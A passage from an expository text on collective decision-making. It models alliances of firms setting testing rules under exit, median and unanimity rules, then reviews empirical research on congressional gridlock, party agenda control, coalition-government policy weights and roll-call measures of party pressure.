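The first rule is 40 days, which is 50 days less than the most cautious firm wants, so that firm leaves. The remaining four have no single middle member, so they settle halfway between the two central preferences, at 30 days. The firm that wants 70 days is now 40 days from the rule, and it leaves too. The median of the last three is 20 days, which all of them can accept.

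The alliance's final rule requires half as many days of testing as its first. If the two firms that left go back to testing for 70 and 90 days, the average across all five firms is 44 days, compared with 46 before the alliance.

The result depends on the tolerance. The next table assumes that the firm furthest from the rule leaves first and that the others then reset the rule.

| Tolerance | Firms that stay | Final rule |
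|---|---|---|
| 50 days or more | All five | 40 days |
| 40 to 49 days | 10, 20, 40 and 70 | 30 days |
| 20 to 39 days | 10, 20 and 40 | 20 days |
| 5 to 19 days | 10 and 20 | 15 days |

The order of departures can also matter. If the tolerance is 25 days and every dissatisfied firm leaves at once, the 10-day firm leaves along with the two most cautious ones, and the remaining two settle at 30 days instead of 20. *On exiting after voting*, by Berga, Bergantiños and colleagues, distinguishes simultaneous from sequential exit in a model where members vote on a policy and then decide whether to stay. When voting, members take into account who would leave. If departures would bring the rule to 20 days, the 20-day firm has no reason to prevent them, since it gets exactly the rule it wants, but the 40-day firm does.

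The 40-day firm could stop the slide to 20 days by keeping the rule off the agenda. When the 90-day firm leaves, the rule is still 40 days, and a vote to cut it to 30 would split the remaining four firms two against two. If changing the rule takes a majority, it stays at 40, which all four can accept. The rule falls to 20 only because the alliance resets it after every departure. So conformity may last longer when someone also controls the agenda.

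The spread of preferences matters just as much. If the most cautious firm wanted 75 days instead of 90, all five firms would stay and the rule would remain at 40. Departures can also make a rule stricter. With preferences of 10, 30, 60, 80 and 90 days and a tolerance of 35, the two least cautious firms leave and the rule rises from 60 days to 80.

So far the rule has set an exact testing period. If it sets a minimum instead, cautious firms can stay and test for longer. With the original preferences and a tolerance of 35 days, a 40-day minimum keeps all five firms and raises the average testing period to 56 days. But with a tolerance of 25 days, the firm that prefers 10 days leaves, the median rises, and the firms that prefer 20 and 40 days follow. The remaining two adopt an 80-day minimum, which makes only one of them test for longer than it prefers. A strict standard may therefore show only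 that the reluctant firms have left.

Membership may also be worth less as an alliance shrinks, which a fixed tolerance doesn't account for. *Stability of jurisdiction structures under the equal share and median rules* (Bogomolnaia, Le Breton and colleagues, 2005) studies communities that place a public project where their median resident lives and split its cost equally. Each departure raises the bill for those who remain, so one exit could encourage the next even if the project stayed where it was.

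### Unanimity and the least willing member

An alliance can avoid driving members out by requiring everyone's consent, but then its least willing member limits what it can do. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious program in a 1980 study of fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic. As Hovi and Sprinz explain in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), Underdal assumed that states act rationally, care only about their own payoffs and judge each measure on its own merits.

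In the five-firm example with a tolerance of 35 days, the 10-day firm would veto any minimum above 45 days. It would prefer a minimum of 10, which would change no firm's behaviour. Where the minimum falls between 10 and 45 days depends on bargaining. A cautious chair who could make one take-it-or-leave-it offer might get 45 days, slightly more than the median rule would produce. No exact period could win every firm's consent, because the 90-day firm would refuse anything below 55 days.

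The right to leave can be a reason to require unanimity. *Stability and voting by committees with exit* (2004), by Berga and colleagues, considers how the founders of a society should choose new members if any founder may quit. If each founder's opinion of a candidate does not depend on who else joins, unanimous approval is the only method that gives founders no reason to vote insincerely, leads none of them to quit, and lets their votes admit any set of candidates.

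Hovi and Sprinz argue that Underdal's law applies less widely than scholars often assume. In 1998 Underdal narrowed it to parties whose participation is indispensable, and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force without the United States. Many bodies also decide by majority, although Hovi and Sprinz cite figures from Breitmeier, Young and Zürn showing that 79% of the decision rules environmental regimes used in practice were consensus or unanimity.

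The law also depends on each party going its own way when they fail to agree. If an existing rule stays in force instead, unanimity lets the most enthusiastic party block its repeal. This veto protects firms less than it protects states that cannot easily withdraw from a treaty, because a reluctant firm can leave the alliance.

Even when every member has a veto, the order of votes can decide the outcome. Suppose two members both prefer either of two reforms to the status quo, but one wants the ambitious version and the other wants the modest one. If the ambitious version comes up first, the member who wants the modest one can veto it, knowing that the other will accept the modest version rather than nothing. The same works in reverse if the modest version comes up first, so whoever sets the order can choose the result by putting their preferred version last.

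### Ways around the least willing member

Underdal accepted that side payments can move a reluctant party. In the 1980s, Britain was the least ambitious member in European negotiations over pollution from large combustion plants. The other governments compensated Britain's former allies until Britain was isolated, and it eventually made concessions. In the five-firm example, the 20-day firm would accept a 55-day minimum without payment, so the alliance would need to compensate only the 10-day firm, and only for the ten days beyond what it already tolerates.

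Members can also accept different duties. The simplest version is the opt-out. Eguia's example is Britain and Denmark, which approved the treaty that led to the euro but stayed out of the currency. An opt-out can hold together a bloc with a single outlier, but the next most reluctant member may then want the same terms, and so on until no bloc is left. Members who would gain from taking part may also ask to opt out, because they would gain even more by letting the others do the work.

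Minimum-participation clauses address this last problem by letting an agreement take effect only once a set number of parties have joined. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that almost all international environmental treaties have such a clause, but that researchers knew little about how well these clauses work.

Suppose each of five identical firms can run longer tests at a cost of 3, and each firm's tests bring a benefit of 1 to every firm, including itself. If all five take part, each gains 5 − 3 = 2. But a firm that stays out while the other four test gains 4, so without a minimum-membership clause nobody takes part. If the agreement holds only with at least four members, four firms join and each gains 4 − 3 = 1. None of them would withdraw, because the agreement would lapse and they would get nothing. The fifth stays out and gains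 4. A clause requiring all five would be better for the industry as a whole, but it would give every firm a veto again.

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) let countries choose the minimum participation threshold in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*. Even countries with a reason to free-ride accept a binding threshold, and an agreement forms that covers only some countries. Like Eguia's three-quarters rule, the threshold works by making each participant's membership decisive. It would lose that effect if firms expected the others to continue testing after one withdrew.

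## Evidence from laws: how many pass and whose position they take

The models of the nine-member body make different predictions about how many policies can change and where those policies end up. When a change needs six votes, a policy at 70 stays in place under conformity but moves to 50 under positive agenda control. Researchers have tested both predictions by counting the important laws that pass and estimating whose position those laws reflect.

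### Counting laws

A policy can change only if it lies outside the gridlock interval, so a wider interval should mean fewer laws. If 100 policies were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the conformity interval, from 30 to 75, would leave 55 of them open to change, and the positive-control interval, from 30 to 60, would leave 70. Elections change members' positions and the number of seats each party holds, so each model's interval changes from one Congress to the next. If a model is right, Congress should pass fewer laws when that model's interval is wider.

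The test also needs a measure of how much Congress got done. David Mayhew counted landmark laws. Binder (1999), in *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96*, instead measured output in proportion to the policy agenda, because ten landmark laws are a better record when the country faces twelve pressing issues than when it faces fifty.

Krehbiel argued in *Pivotal Politics* that gridlock is normal even when one party holds both Congress and the presidency. Winning the pivots' consent nearly always requires votes from the other party, which would also explain why winning coalitions are usually bipartisan.

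In their 2003 study of Congress since the Second World War, Chiou and Rothenberg compared this baseline, which has no parties, with three models that include them. They located legislators with Keith Poole's common space scores, which put members of both chambers on one scale. In the baseline, the median senator proposes a bill, and a filibuster pivot on either side may block it. The House median then accepts or rejects it, the president signs or vetoes it, and the override pivots decide whether a veto stands. The other models add agenda-setting by the majority party, party unity, or strong presidential leadership, in which members of the president's party follow the president.

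Intervals from the party-unity and strong presidential leadership models explained how much gridlock there was, but those from the no-party and agenda-setting models did not. In the first two models, members act on a position other than their own, so the result favoured conformity, whether to a party median or to a president.

Each Congress lasts two years, so half a century supplies only about 25 observations. Chiou and Rothenberg (2006), in *Preferences, Parties, and Legislative Productivity*, extended the data back to the late nineteenth century. To do this, they had to decide what it took to end a filibuster before 1917, when the Senate adopted Rule 22 and first allowed a two-thirds vote to close debate. Formally, a single senator could hold up a bill indefinitely before then. A model built on this assumption would have almost no predictive value, because hardly any bill could pass.

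Chiou and Rothenberg give several reasons to think the real threshold was lower. Senate precedents had weakened delaying tactics, long filibusters exhausted the people who conducted them, and senators who dealt with one another year after year could have kept to an informal limit. Chiou and Rothenberg therefore tried a range of thresholds, mainly between a simple majority and two thirds. The party-unity model explained the record better than the no-party model, the agenda-setting model or the president-led version, which had done well in the shorter period. The results also suggested that Rule 22 had changed Senate practice very little.

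### What one Congress leaves to the next

Adding more years does not help if every year's prediction rests on the same mistake. According to Woon and Cook, earlier tests of gridlock theories assumed that status quo policies have a fixed, even spread, so the predicted number of laws depends only on the width of the gridlock interval. That assumption contradicts the theories, which predict that each Congress moves policies from outside its gridlock interval to inside. The next Congress should therefore start with policies bunched where the last one left them.

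To see how much this can matter, suppose the nine-member body starts with 100 evenly spaced policies, needs six votes to change any of them, and holds two sessions. In the first, the coalition is the five lowest members, as before. The member at 50 then changes sides, so in the second session the coalition is the members from 50 to 90. Its median is 70, and the median of the four members now outside it is 25.

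Under positive control, the first session's interval runs from 30 to 60. The 30 policies below 30 rise to 30, and the ten above 90 fall to 30. The 30 policies between 60 and 90 each move as far below 60 as they had been above it, joining the 30 already between 30 and 60. The session ends with 40 policies at exactly 30 and 60 spread evenly from 30 to 60. In the second session, the interval runs from 40 to 70, because raising a policy requires the consent of the member at 40. The new coalition can raise every policy below 40. These are the 40 policies at 30 and the 20 between 30 and 40, so it passes 60 laws.

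With full conformity on both sides, the first session's interval runs from 30 to 75. The 30 policies below it rise to 30, and the 25 above it fall to between 50 and 75. The second session's interval runs from 25 to 70, which contains all the inherited policies except the ten between 70 and 75, so only those ten can change.

| | Conformity | Positive control |
|---|---|---|
| Gridlock interval, first session | 30 to 75 | 30 to 60 |
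| Gridlock interval, second session | 25 to 70 | 40 to 70 |
| Laws in the second session, assuming an even spread | 55 | 70 |
| Laws in the second session, from inherited policies | 10 | 60 |

Suppose the second session passes 60 laws. A researcher who assumes that existing policies are evenly spread finds that the conformity prediction is off by five laws and the positive control prediction by ten, and concludes that the coalition disciplines its members. A researcher who tracks policies from one session to the next finds that the positive control prediction is exactly right and the conformity prediction is off by 50. Both use the same members, votes and laws, and they disagree only about where policies stood when the second session began.

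If nobody's position changed before a third session, both models would predict no laws, since every policy would be inside the interval. Real Congresses with stable membership still pass laws, partly because events such as inflation or a new technology can change what an old law does. Woon and Cook allow for this by randomly shifting each inherited policy. One version adds a normally distributed shock, and another averages the policy with a draw from a uniform distribution.

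They then calculate how probable each model makes the actual number of laws passed by the 27 Congresses from 1947 to 2000. The results are log-likelihoods, the natural logarithms of those probabilities. A number closer to zero means a better fit, and a difference of one means that the observed record is about 2.7 times as probable under the better-fitting model. The next table gives the results with averaged shocks for four versions of Binder's measure. Level 1 includes the most issues and level 5 only the most salient, so results can be compared only within a column.

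| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | −155.5 | −119.2 | −106.3 | −83.0 |
| Positive control | −162.3 | −126.9 | −108.7 | −80.9 |
| Negative control | −164.6 | −134.1 | −117.9 | −87.9 |
| Party unity | −159.3 | −132.9 | −117.2 | −101.9 |
| Strong presidential leadership | −176.9 | −146.6 | −130.0 | −110.1 |

The model without parties fits best for most issues. Positive agenda control fits better only at level 5, where it makes the observed record about nine times as probable. With normally distributed shocks, that ratio rises to about 2,500, and positive agenda control already fits slightly better at level 3. Party unity fits best only at level 2 with normal shocks, and by just half a point. Strong presidential leadership, one of the two models that succeeded in 2003, fits worst in almost every comparison.

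These figures support Woon and Cook's conclusion that parties use agenda power on highly salient legislation but don't impose strong unity on votes. The evidence against party unity is stronger than the evidence for agenda control. On the most salient issues, the party unity model trails the positive control model by about 21 points with either kind of shock, but the positive control model's lead over the no-party model depends heavily on which kind Woon and Cook use. The short distance between the medians that Wiseman and Wright described may be part of the reason the evidence for agenda control is weaker.

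Positive control fits better than party unity in 17 of the 27 Congresses, often by a small margin. The largest gaps are in the 88th, 89th, 94th and 95th Congresses, in the 1960s and 1970s. For each of these, Woon and Cook's party-unity model has an interval of zero width and predicts with certainty that Congress will resolve every issue. Congress did not, so the model gives the actual outcome a probability of zero. Woon and Cook attribute the zero-width interval to unified Democratic government with enough Senate seats to end a filibuster, although the president during the 94th was a Republican, Gerald Ford.

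So the test rejects complete party unity. A party whose leaders could unite all but a few members would still face gridlock with 60 senators, and none of the five models describes such a party. The positive control model also performs poorly in the 103rd Congress (1993–1994), and the party unity model performs much better than it in the 96th (1979–1980).

Woon and Cook also tested negative control without filibusters or vetoes, the version closest to Cox and McCubbins's original theory. On the most salient issues, with normal shocks and the House majority as gatekeeper, dropping the supermajority requirements worsened the fit from −86.5 to −119.2, but on the widest set of issues, with averaged shocks, it improved the fit from −164.6 to −156.2. A majority's power to block therefore explains little of the record on major laws unless the model also includes the minority's power to block.

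### Locating policies and sorting laws

Researchers who don't know the positions of status quo policies can model how policies carry over from one Congress to the next. Richman (2011), in *Parties, Pivots, and Policy*, instead estimated their positions relative to legislators' positions and used the estimates to test the theories. Richman found both kinds of party influence. Parties pressured the pivots and blocked changes that would have rolled the party, which together widened the range of policies that Congress could not change.

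Richman's finding is easier to reconcile with Woon and Cook's than it first appears, because pressure on a few pivots is a much weaker assumption than every member acting as the party median. In the nine-member body, a coalition opposed to lowering a policy of 65 would need to win over only the member at 60, who would otherwise provide the sixth vote needed to lower it. If that member voted against the change, the policy would stay at 65, and nobody else would have voted against their own wishes.

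Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, question which laws researchers have been counting. A gridlock interval is a range of positions from left to right, so it should predict only laws on which left and right disagree. A law to rebuild bridges after a flood might be just as important but unrelated to the interval. Gray and Jenkins divided Mayhew's landmark laws into those that invoke ideological preferences and those that do not. They found that as the interval widened, Congress passed fewer ideological laws and more of the others, which a combined count could easily have hidden.

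For the ideological laws, the no-party model explained the variation better than theories of partisan agenda control. This is a problem for Woon and Cook's conclusion, because landmark laws are prominent by definition, so agenda power should show up in them. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, since salience and ideology are different ways of sorting laws. But the case for agenda control is not strong if it depends on which important laws are counted.

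### When the members are separate parties

A coalition government resembles an alliance of firms more closely than a party in Congress does. A party in Congress has one name and one set of leaders, while each party in a coalition has its own leaders, staff and supporters, answers separately to voters for the government's results at the next election, and can leave the coalition. Unlike an alliance of firms, however, a government can adopt only one policy on each question.

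Martin and Vanberg (2014), in *Parties and Policymaking in Multiparty Governments*, tested three accounts of whose position a coalition government's policy reflects. The first applies the median voter theorem to parties and predicts that the party containing the median legislator gets its way, whether or not it is in the government. Michael Laver and Norman Schofield wrote that such a party could go on holiday without losing control of policy. The second account is ministerial autonomy, in which each minister decides policy within the ministry because colleagues have neither the time nor the expert staff to rewrite the minister's bills. This is close to giving each minister positive agenda control over one subject. The third account is a compromise, in which policy is an average of the coalition partners' positions, weighted by how many seats each contributes.

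Martin and Vanberg had no direct measure of a bill's policy position, so they looked at how much parliament changed the bill. They assumed that ministers introduce bills at their own party's position, since a new bill is a chance to show supporters what the party wants. The further that position is from where the law must end up, the more parliament has to amend the bill.

Suppose a party at 4 on a 20-point scale governs with a party at 10. The party at 4 holds two thirds of the coalition's seats, so a compromise weighted by seats falls at 6. The median legislator belongs to the party at 10. If the median legislator decides, parliament should amend bills from the party at 4 heavily and leave those from the party at 10 alone. If the partners compromise, bills from the party at 10 should change more, because they start four points from the compromise and those from the party at 4 start only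 two points away. Under ministerial autonomy, these distances should not affect how much parliament changes a bill.

The study covers 1,109 government bills from Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, introduced between the early 1980s and the early 2000s. More than two thirds concern tax and welfare. Expert surveys supplied each party's position on five policy areas. For every bill, Martin and Vanberg counted the articles and sub-articles that parliament altered, added or deleted, and controlled for the bill's length, time in parliament, country and subject. Parliament changed about 30% of the articles in a typical bill, ranging from roughly 20% in Denmark to nearly 50% in Germany.

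Distance from the legislative median and distance from the compromise each predicted amendments when tested separately. Four points of distance from the median party raised the expected number of changes by about 25%. Four points from the compromise raised it by almost 50%, from 5.4 changes to 8.1 in an average bill. The two distances have a correlation of 0.43, so either could have predicted amendments only because it was correlated with the other.

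Martin and Vanberg compared how well the median-party model and the compromise model fitted each bill, and the compromise model did better on 654 of the 1,109. They also included distance from the median party and distance from the compromise in a single model. The estimated effect of distance from the median party fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of distance from the compromise hardly changed. Disagreement between the minister and the opposition had no detectable effect, even when the government lacked a majority and needed opposition votes.

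The 50% figure describes unusually divisive bills. About 60% of bills came from a minister whose party was within one point of the compromise, and only 10% from a minister whose party was more than four points away. At a distance of one point, the estimate implies about 10% more changes. Martin and Vanberg counted amendments but did not measure where the bills finished. They infer that the changes pulled bills towards the compromise because bills that started further from it changed more. If some ministers settle their differences in cabinet and introduce the compromise, those bills would pass with few changes, and the study would understate how far their parties had moved.

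Still, the result is hard to reconcile with ministerial autonomy, at least in these countries. All three have strong parliamentary committees that cover the same subjects as the ministries, hold hearings and can force amendments on an unwilling minister. Martin and Vanberg (2020), in *Coalition government, legislative institutions, and public policy in parliamentary democracies*, theorize that compromise depends on such institutions. In their theory, policy reflects all the partners' positions when parties can enforce their bargains, and otherwise follows the position of the party that runs the ministry. If the same is true of companies, each member of an alliance is likely to follow its own preference when the alliance cannot check what its members do.

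### How much weight each partner carries

A compromise differs from conformity to the coalition median. In a coalition of two parties, the median legislator always belongs to the larger one, so strict conformity would give the smaller party nothing. In the example with parties at 4 and 10, strict conformity would put policy at 4. If seats are the right weights, a weighted average puts it at 6.

Albarello (2023), in *Coalition policy in multiparty governments*, estimated the weights from 107 coalition governments in nine Western European countries between 1945 and 1998. The positions come from the Comparative Manifesto Project, whose coders classify statements in party manifestos and in the programmes that new governments announce. They code both in the same way, so parties and governments have positions on a common left–right scale.

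In Albarello's model, a government's position is the weighted average of its parties' positions, plus a constant for any general lean. A party's weight is its share of seats, s, raised to a power β, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the partners:

weight of party j = sⱼ^β / (s₁^β + s₂^β + …)

Partners' weights are proportional to their seats when β is 1 and equal when β is 0. For example, if one party has 40% of the seats in parliament and its partner has 10%, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2 when β is 1, and 0.5 each when β is 0. Estimating β from the data then shows which value from 0 to 1 fits best.

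The estimates were inconsistent with proportional weights in every version of the model and consistent with equal ones, although a range of size effects near zero would also fit. Parties had more influence if they were closer to the median of the whole legislature or supplied the prime minister, and both of these mattered more than size. For example, suppose two coalition partners of equal size are 20 units apart on a 200-unit scale, and one is at the legislative median. If that party takes over the prime minister's office from the other, its estimated weight rises from 0.21 to 0.86 and the government's estimated position moves 13 units towards it.

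Being the median party within the coalition made no detectable difference. Of Albarello's results, this one bears most directly on the conformity model, which predicts that the coalition's middle position decides everything. Parties outside the government, including those that had agreed to support it in parliament, also had no detectable influence.

The prime minister's party usually leads the negotiations and can choose its partners, so its extra weight looks more like agenda power than members deferring to a middle position. But Albarello does not claim to have shown causation, and a party may lead the negotiations because it was already in a strong position. Government programmes also record only what the partners intended to do, so Albarello checked which election pledges governments carried out. Influence was again not proportional to seats, but those data covered only 32 parties.

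Albarello's results do not overturn Martin and Vanberg's, even though Martin and Vanberg weight the coalition compromise by seats. They also tried other weights and still found that bills from ministers far from the compromise changed more, although seats fitted their data better than the alternative measure of bargaining power. Both studies place policy between the partners' positions, but they disagree about how far a large party can move it toward its own.

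A partner's influence may also depend on whether it could join another coalition. Mark Kayser, Matthias Orlowski and Jochen Rehmert studied what happens when opinion polls shift while a coalition is in office. According to Hertie School's summary of their findings, *Who gets what and when in coalition governments*, polls rarely change an existing government's policy unless they change a partner's chance of leaving for a different government after new elections. By analogy, a firm in an alliance would gain more leverage from having a rival alliance ready to take it in than from merely becoming more popular with customers, which would add little.

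### The same law by different routes

The position of a law shows where bargaining ended, but neither it nor a count of laws shows how the members got there. In the nine-member body, with a simple majority deciding and a status quo of 60, a new law at 40 could have come about in several ways. The coalition median may have made a closed offer that left the member at 50 as well off as before. The members at 30 and 50 may have argued and then each given up ten points. Or the leaders may have wanted 30, threatened the moderates with the loss of their committee seats, and got only part of what they asked for.

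Better measurement of laws would not remove this problem, which also appears in another form in the studies of coalition governments. Martin and Vanberg, like Albarello, give each party a single position on each question, as though its legislators had already agreed among themselves. If all the members of a Danish or Dutch party vote for a compromise that half of them dislike, neither study can detect the disagreement.

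Yet how members reach an agreement can affect how long it lasts. Suppose two alliances of firms adopted the same standard on the same day, one by compensating reluctant members and the other by making an offer that suited every member. The first would be more likely to lose members once the compensation stopped.

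## Evidence from recorded votes

Roll-call votes at least record how each member voted, while a law's position can't show whether its supporters voted for it willingly. Cox and McCubbins use these votes to argue that the majority party has controlled the agenda of the US House since 1890, when the House adopted Speaker Thomas Reed's rules. If so, a majority of the party's members should rarely vote against a bill that passes.

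### How often the majority loses

Cox and McCubbins found that the majority party was almost never rolled on final passage. Wiseman and Wright reanalysed their counts for 61 Congresses using DW-NOMINATE scores, which place each member between −1 (liberal) and 1 (conservative) based on nearly all of the member's recorded votes. Their simplest regression implies that when the majority party's median is 0.2 from the floor median, the majority is rolled about 1.5 times in a two-year Congress and the minority about 17 times.

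Some of this imbalance would exist in a House with no party organisation. If status quos are evenly spread, the number of votes a party loses in such a House is proportional to the distance between its median and the floor's. That distance has on average been three times as large for the minority, so the minority should lose about three times as often. The regressions imply that it loses about 11 times as often. This is decent evidence that the majority does something to avoid defeat, but it does not separate agenda control from conformity, because both prevent rolls of the majority.

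Final-passage votes also leave out earlier defeats. Suppose the status quo is 60 and the coalition brings a bill at 40 to the floor under an open rule. A member outside the coalition moves to amend the bill to 50. The coalition members at 10, 20, 30 and 40 vote no and lose five to four. The final vote is then between 50 and 60, and all five coalition members vote yes and win. Counting only final-passage votes would record a success for the coalition, although four of its five members lost the amendment vote that settled the policy.

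Party unity votes, on which most Democrats oppose most Republicans, include amendments and motions as well as bills. Majorities lose these votes more often than votes on bills alone. According to Roll Call's *House GOP had lowest win rate on party unity votes since 1982* (2024), House Democrats won 91.4% of them in 2022, when they held the majority, and Senate Democrats won 91.5% in 2023. The House Republican majority did unusually badly in 2023. One explanation in the article is that the party had a narrow margin and its hard-liners had become willing to withhold support for its procedural control of the House. Cox and McCubbins's theory depends on members giving that support.

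These win rates are not the inverse of roll rates, because a member can also lose by voting for a measure that fails. Carson and colleagues call this a disappointment and distinguish it from a roll. A party that suffers a disappointment has got its proposal to a vote but misjudged what the floor would accept. In a roll, the losers would usually have preferred to keep the question off the floor, so only rolls are evidence that negative agenda control has failed.

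Such failures are more common in some state legislatures. In Texas, where Republicans have held both chambers for more than two decades, Shor and Kistner report that Democrats and a few Republicans roll the majority party on about one floor vote in 20. They also find that, across the states, Democratic majorities influence the agenda more than Republican ones do, and they think existing theories cannot explain the difference.

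### A median that moves with elections

The models are hard to tell apart when the majority party's median is close to the floor median, but that distance varies by period. In Wiseman and Wright's scores for 1857 to 2000, the floor median moves between two fairly stable party medians, with a standard deviation of 0.22 compared with 0.09 for each party. When control of the House passed from the Democrats to the Republicans and back in the elections of 1878 to 1882, the floor median went from −0.23 to 0.30 and then to −0.25. It stayed closer to the middle from the 1940s to the early 1970s, when conservative southern Democrats often voted with Republicans. Those decades should provide the most informative tests because the floor median was farther from the majority's.

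Elections account for most of this movement. The majority party's identity and seat count alone explained 83% of the variation in the floor median. Adding controls for the historical period and measures of each party's internal divisions raised this to 96%. On average, about 92% of newly elected Republicans stood to the right of the previous House's median, and about 90% of new Democrats stood to its left. A party that wins seats therefore moves the floor median towards itself before its leaders schedule any bills.

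Wiseman and Wright then tested whether majority rolls increase as the two medians move further apart, as they expect in a House without agenda control. They analysed the number of rolls instead of the roll rate because the House holds fewer final-passage votes when the medians are close, so the rate might not fall even when the majority has fewer defeats.

Wiseman and Wright found that the majority party loses more often when its median is further from the floor median, and concluded against Cox and McCubbins. But the evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. An extra 0.1 between the medians goes with only 0.3 to 0.4 more majority rolls per Congress. Across four versions of the regression, the t-statistics range from 1.58 to 1.96, where about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and none of the four explains more than 13% of the variation. The minority should also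 lose more often as the floor median moves away from it, but this result is clear only after adjusting for the number of votes held. Wiseman and Wright accept that the majority seldom loses and that something other than its distance from the floor median seems to affect how it fares. These findings are consistent with an imperfect form of negative control, in which the majority usually, but not always, keeps bills it opposes off the floor.

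### Who loses when control changes hands

Republicans gained 52 seats in the 1994 election and took the House for the first time in 40 years, which allowed Carson and colleagues to compare each party in and out of power. They calculated each member's roll rate in votes on final passage, special rules (resolutions that set the terms for debating a bill) and conference reports (the versions of bills agreed between House and Senate). The table gives the estimated roll rate of a member at a typical distance from the floor median.

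| Vote | Republicans before 1994 election | Republicans after | Democrats before 1994 election | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special rules | 60.7% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 58.6% |
| Final passage | 34.1% | 9.8% | 8.7% | 24.5% |
| Conference reports | 31.3% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 17.2% |

After 1994, the parties changed places on every kind of vote. Carson and colleagues found that the new Republican majority used the agenda much as the Democratic majority before it had, although some observers thought the Republican leaders had been far more aggressive. Democrats in the minority lost less often than Republicans had when they were in the minority.

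The comparison controls for how far each member was from the floor median, but not for the policies the new majority inherited. Suppose a body without parties has left most of its policies at 40, and an election then moves its median to 60. Free votes move those policies to 60, with a cutpoint of 50, and members to the left of 50 lose each time to those on the right. The left would appear to have lost control of the agenda, although its losses resulted only from the election. Carson and colleagues assume evenly spread status quos, so they cannot rule out this explanation for some of the switch.

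Differences within the majority party are more informative about the mechanism. Under full conformity, no majority member would be rolled, whereas agenda control would protect members between the party median and the floor median but not those on the extreme wing. Carson and colleagues estimated separate effects for these two groups. The roll rates below are their coefficients converted into percentages.

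| Vote and period | Between the two medians | Majority party's extreme wing | All other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special rules, before | 8.9% | 7.9% | 53.4% |
| Special rules, after | 3.7% | 3.8% | 65.8% |
| Final passage, before | 9.8% | 7.5% | 37.1% |
| Final passage, after | 6.5% | 9.4% | 37.8% |
| Conference reports, after | 6.4% | 14.6% | 29.0% |

The table omits conference reports before the 1994 election because the published coefficients duplicate those for final passage afterwards, apparently through a printing error.

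After 1994, the extreme wing lost more often than the moderates on final passage and more than twice as often on conference reports. Conformity cannot explain this, and the agenda model is not exactly right either, since it predicts no rolls between the medians. Under the Democrats, moderates lost slightly more often than the left wing on final passage, which none of the simple models predicts. Carson and colleagues speculate that after four decades in power the Democrats had already changed the policies they all disliked and had begun to satisfy their left wing at the moderates' expense.

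On votes over special rules, by contrast, moderates and extremists in the majority lost about equally rarely, as conformity predicts. Cox and McCubbins's theory can accommodate this, because the party has to win procedural votes to control the agenda. But these figures can't show that any members voted against their own preferences, since they may have voted for a rule because they expected to like the bill that came with it.

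### Pressure on close votes

To identify members who gave way to pressure, researchers need to estimate how those members would have voted without it. In *Estimating Party Influence on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, Snyder and Groseclose (1997) based this estimate on lopsided votes, which should reflect members' own preferences because leaders have little reason to press anyone when the result is not in doubt. They then tested whether knowing a member's party improved predictions of close votes after accounting for those preferences.

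In the nine-member body, the method would identify the moderates who helped to move policy from 40 to 30. The members at 40 and 50 would rather keep policy at 40, and on lopsided votes they would vote as moderates. On this close vote they side with the member at 10 because of their coalition membership, not their preferences. A count of rolls would not detect this influence because they were on the winning side.

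Snyder and Groseclose reported strong evidence of party pressure in both chambers in nearly every Congress from 1871 to 1995, with no large, systematic difference between House and Senate. In the House since the Second World War, the pressure was especially common on procedural votes (on the rule for a bill, cutting off debate, and sending a bill back to committee). It was also common on budget resolutions, taxes, social security and welfare. A combination of conformity and agenda control fits this pattern better than either alone, with conformity concentrated on the votes that give the majority control of the agenda.

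*Party pressure in the U.S. state legislatures* uses a related method to study 27 lower chambers. It also reports detectable party influence, on 44% of all recorded votes and 69% of close ones. The frequency varied widely between chambers and was related to how far members treated the legislature as a career and to the state's social and economic diversity.

McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001), in *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress*, disputed the method, partly because lopsided votes provide too little information about moderates. Suppose every lopsided vote in the nine-member body separates one or two members at either end from the rest. The members at 40, 50 and 60 then have identical records on those votes, so a researcher would give them identical positions. On a close vote with a cutpoint of 55, the members at 40 and 50 vote one way and the member at 60 votes the other. The member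 at 60 also belongs to a different side from the other two, so party appears to explain a difference that really comes from preferences. The error should be worst when the parties barely overlap and members vote very predictably, so it is a serious concern for recent Congresses.

Snyder and Groseclose (2001), in *Estimating Party Influence on Roll Call Voting*, replied that their estimates for moderates were not significantly less accurate than those for extremists. They pointed out that voting is partly random, so moderates often join the extremists on a lopsided vote. If the members at 10 and 20 oppose a bill, the member at 40 is more likely to join them by chance than the member at 60, and over many votes this difference helps distinguish the two. Some of the votes they classed as lopsided also split the chamber evenly, because a measure that needs two thirds to pass falls far short with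 only half. Such votes separate moderates as well as any close vote does. This is a good answer if voting is random enough, but researchers have to estimate how random it is from the same votes.

McCarty and colleagues analyzed House votes from 1947 to 1998, giving each party a separate cutpoint on every vote, the position that divides predicted yes votes from predicted no votes. If leaders had pressed their moderates, the two parties' cutpoints would differ. Using separate cutpoints improved the predictions only marginally at best. However, they also found that legislators' estimated positions changed when they switched parties. They interpreted this as party discipline that affects a member's whole record instead of a few close votes.

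The finding about switchers complicates the use of these scores for other purposes. Wiseman and Wright cite the small improvement that McCarty and colleagues found as a reason to trust DW-NOMINATE scores as measures of preference. But suppose all five coalition members conformed on every vote. Their records would be identical, so a researcher would place them at the same point. A single cutpoint would then predict every vote, and the test would detect no discipline even though discipline was total. The small improvement is therefore evidence against pressure that varies from vote to vote, but not against steady conformity.

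Even a correct estimate of the party effect would be hard to interpret. *The Coefficient of Party Influence*, Krehbiel's critique of the method, shows that different kinds of influence can produce the same coefficient, and that when one party's influence grows, the coefficient may rise, fall or stay the same. Suppose the coalition's leaders win over their moderates for a bill, and the outsiders' leaders later persuade some of their own members to support it too. Leaders now influence more members, but the two sides vote more alike, so the estimated party effect shrinks.

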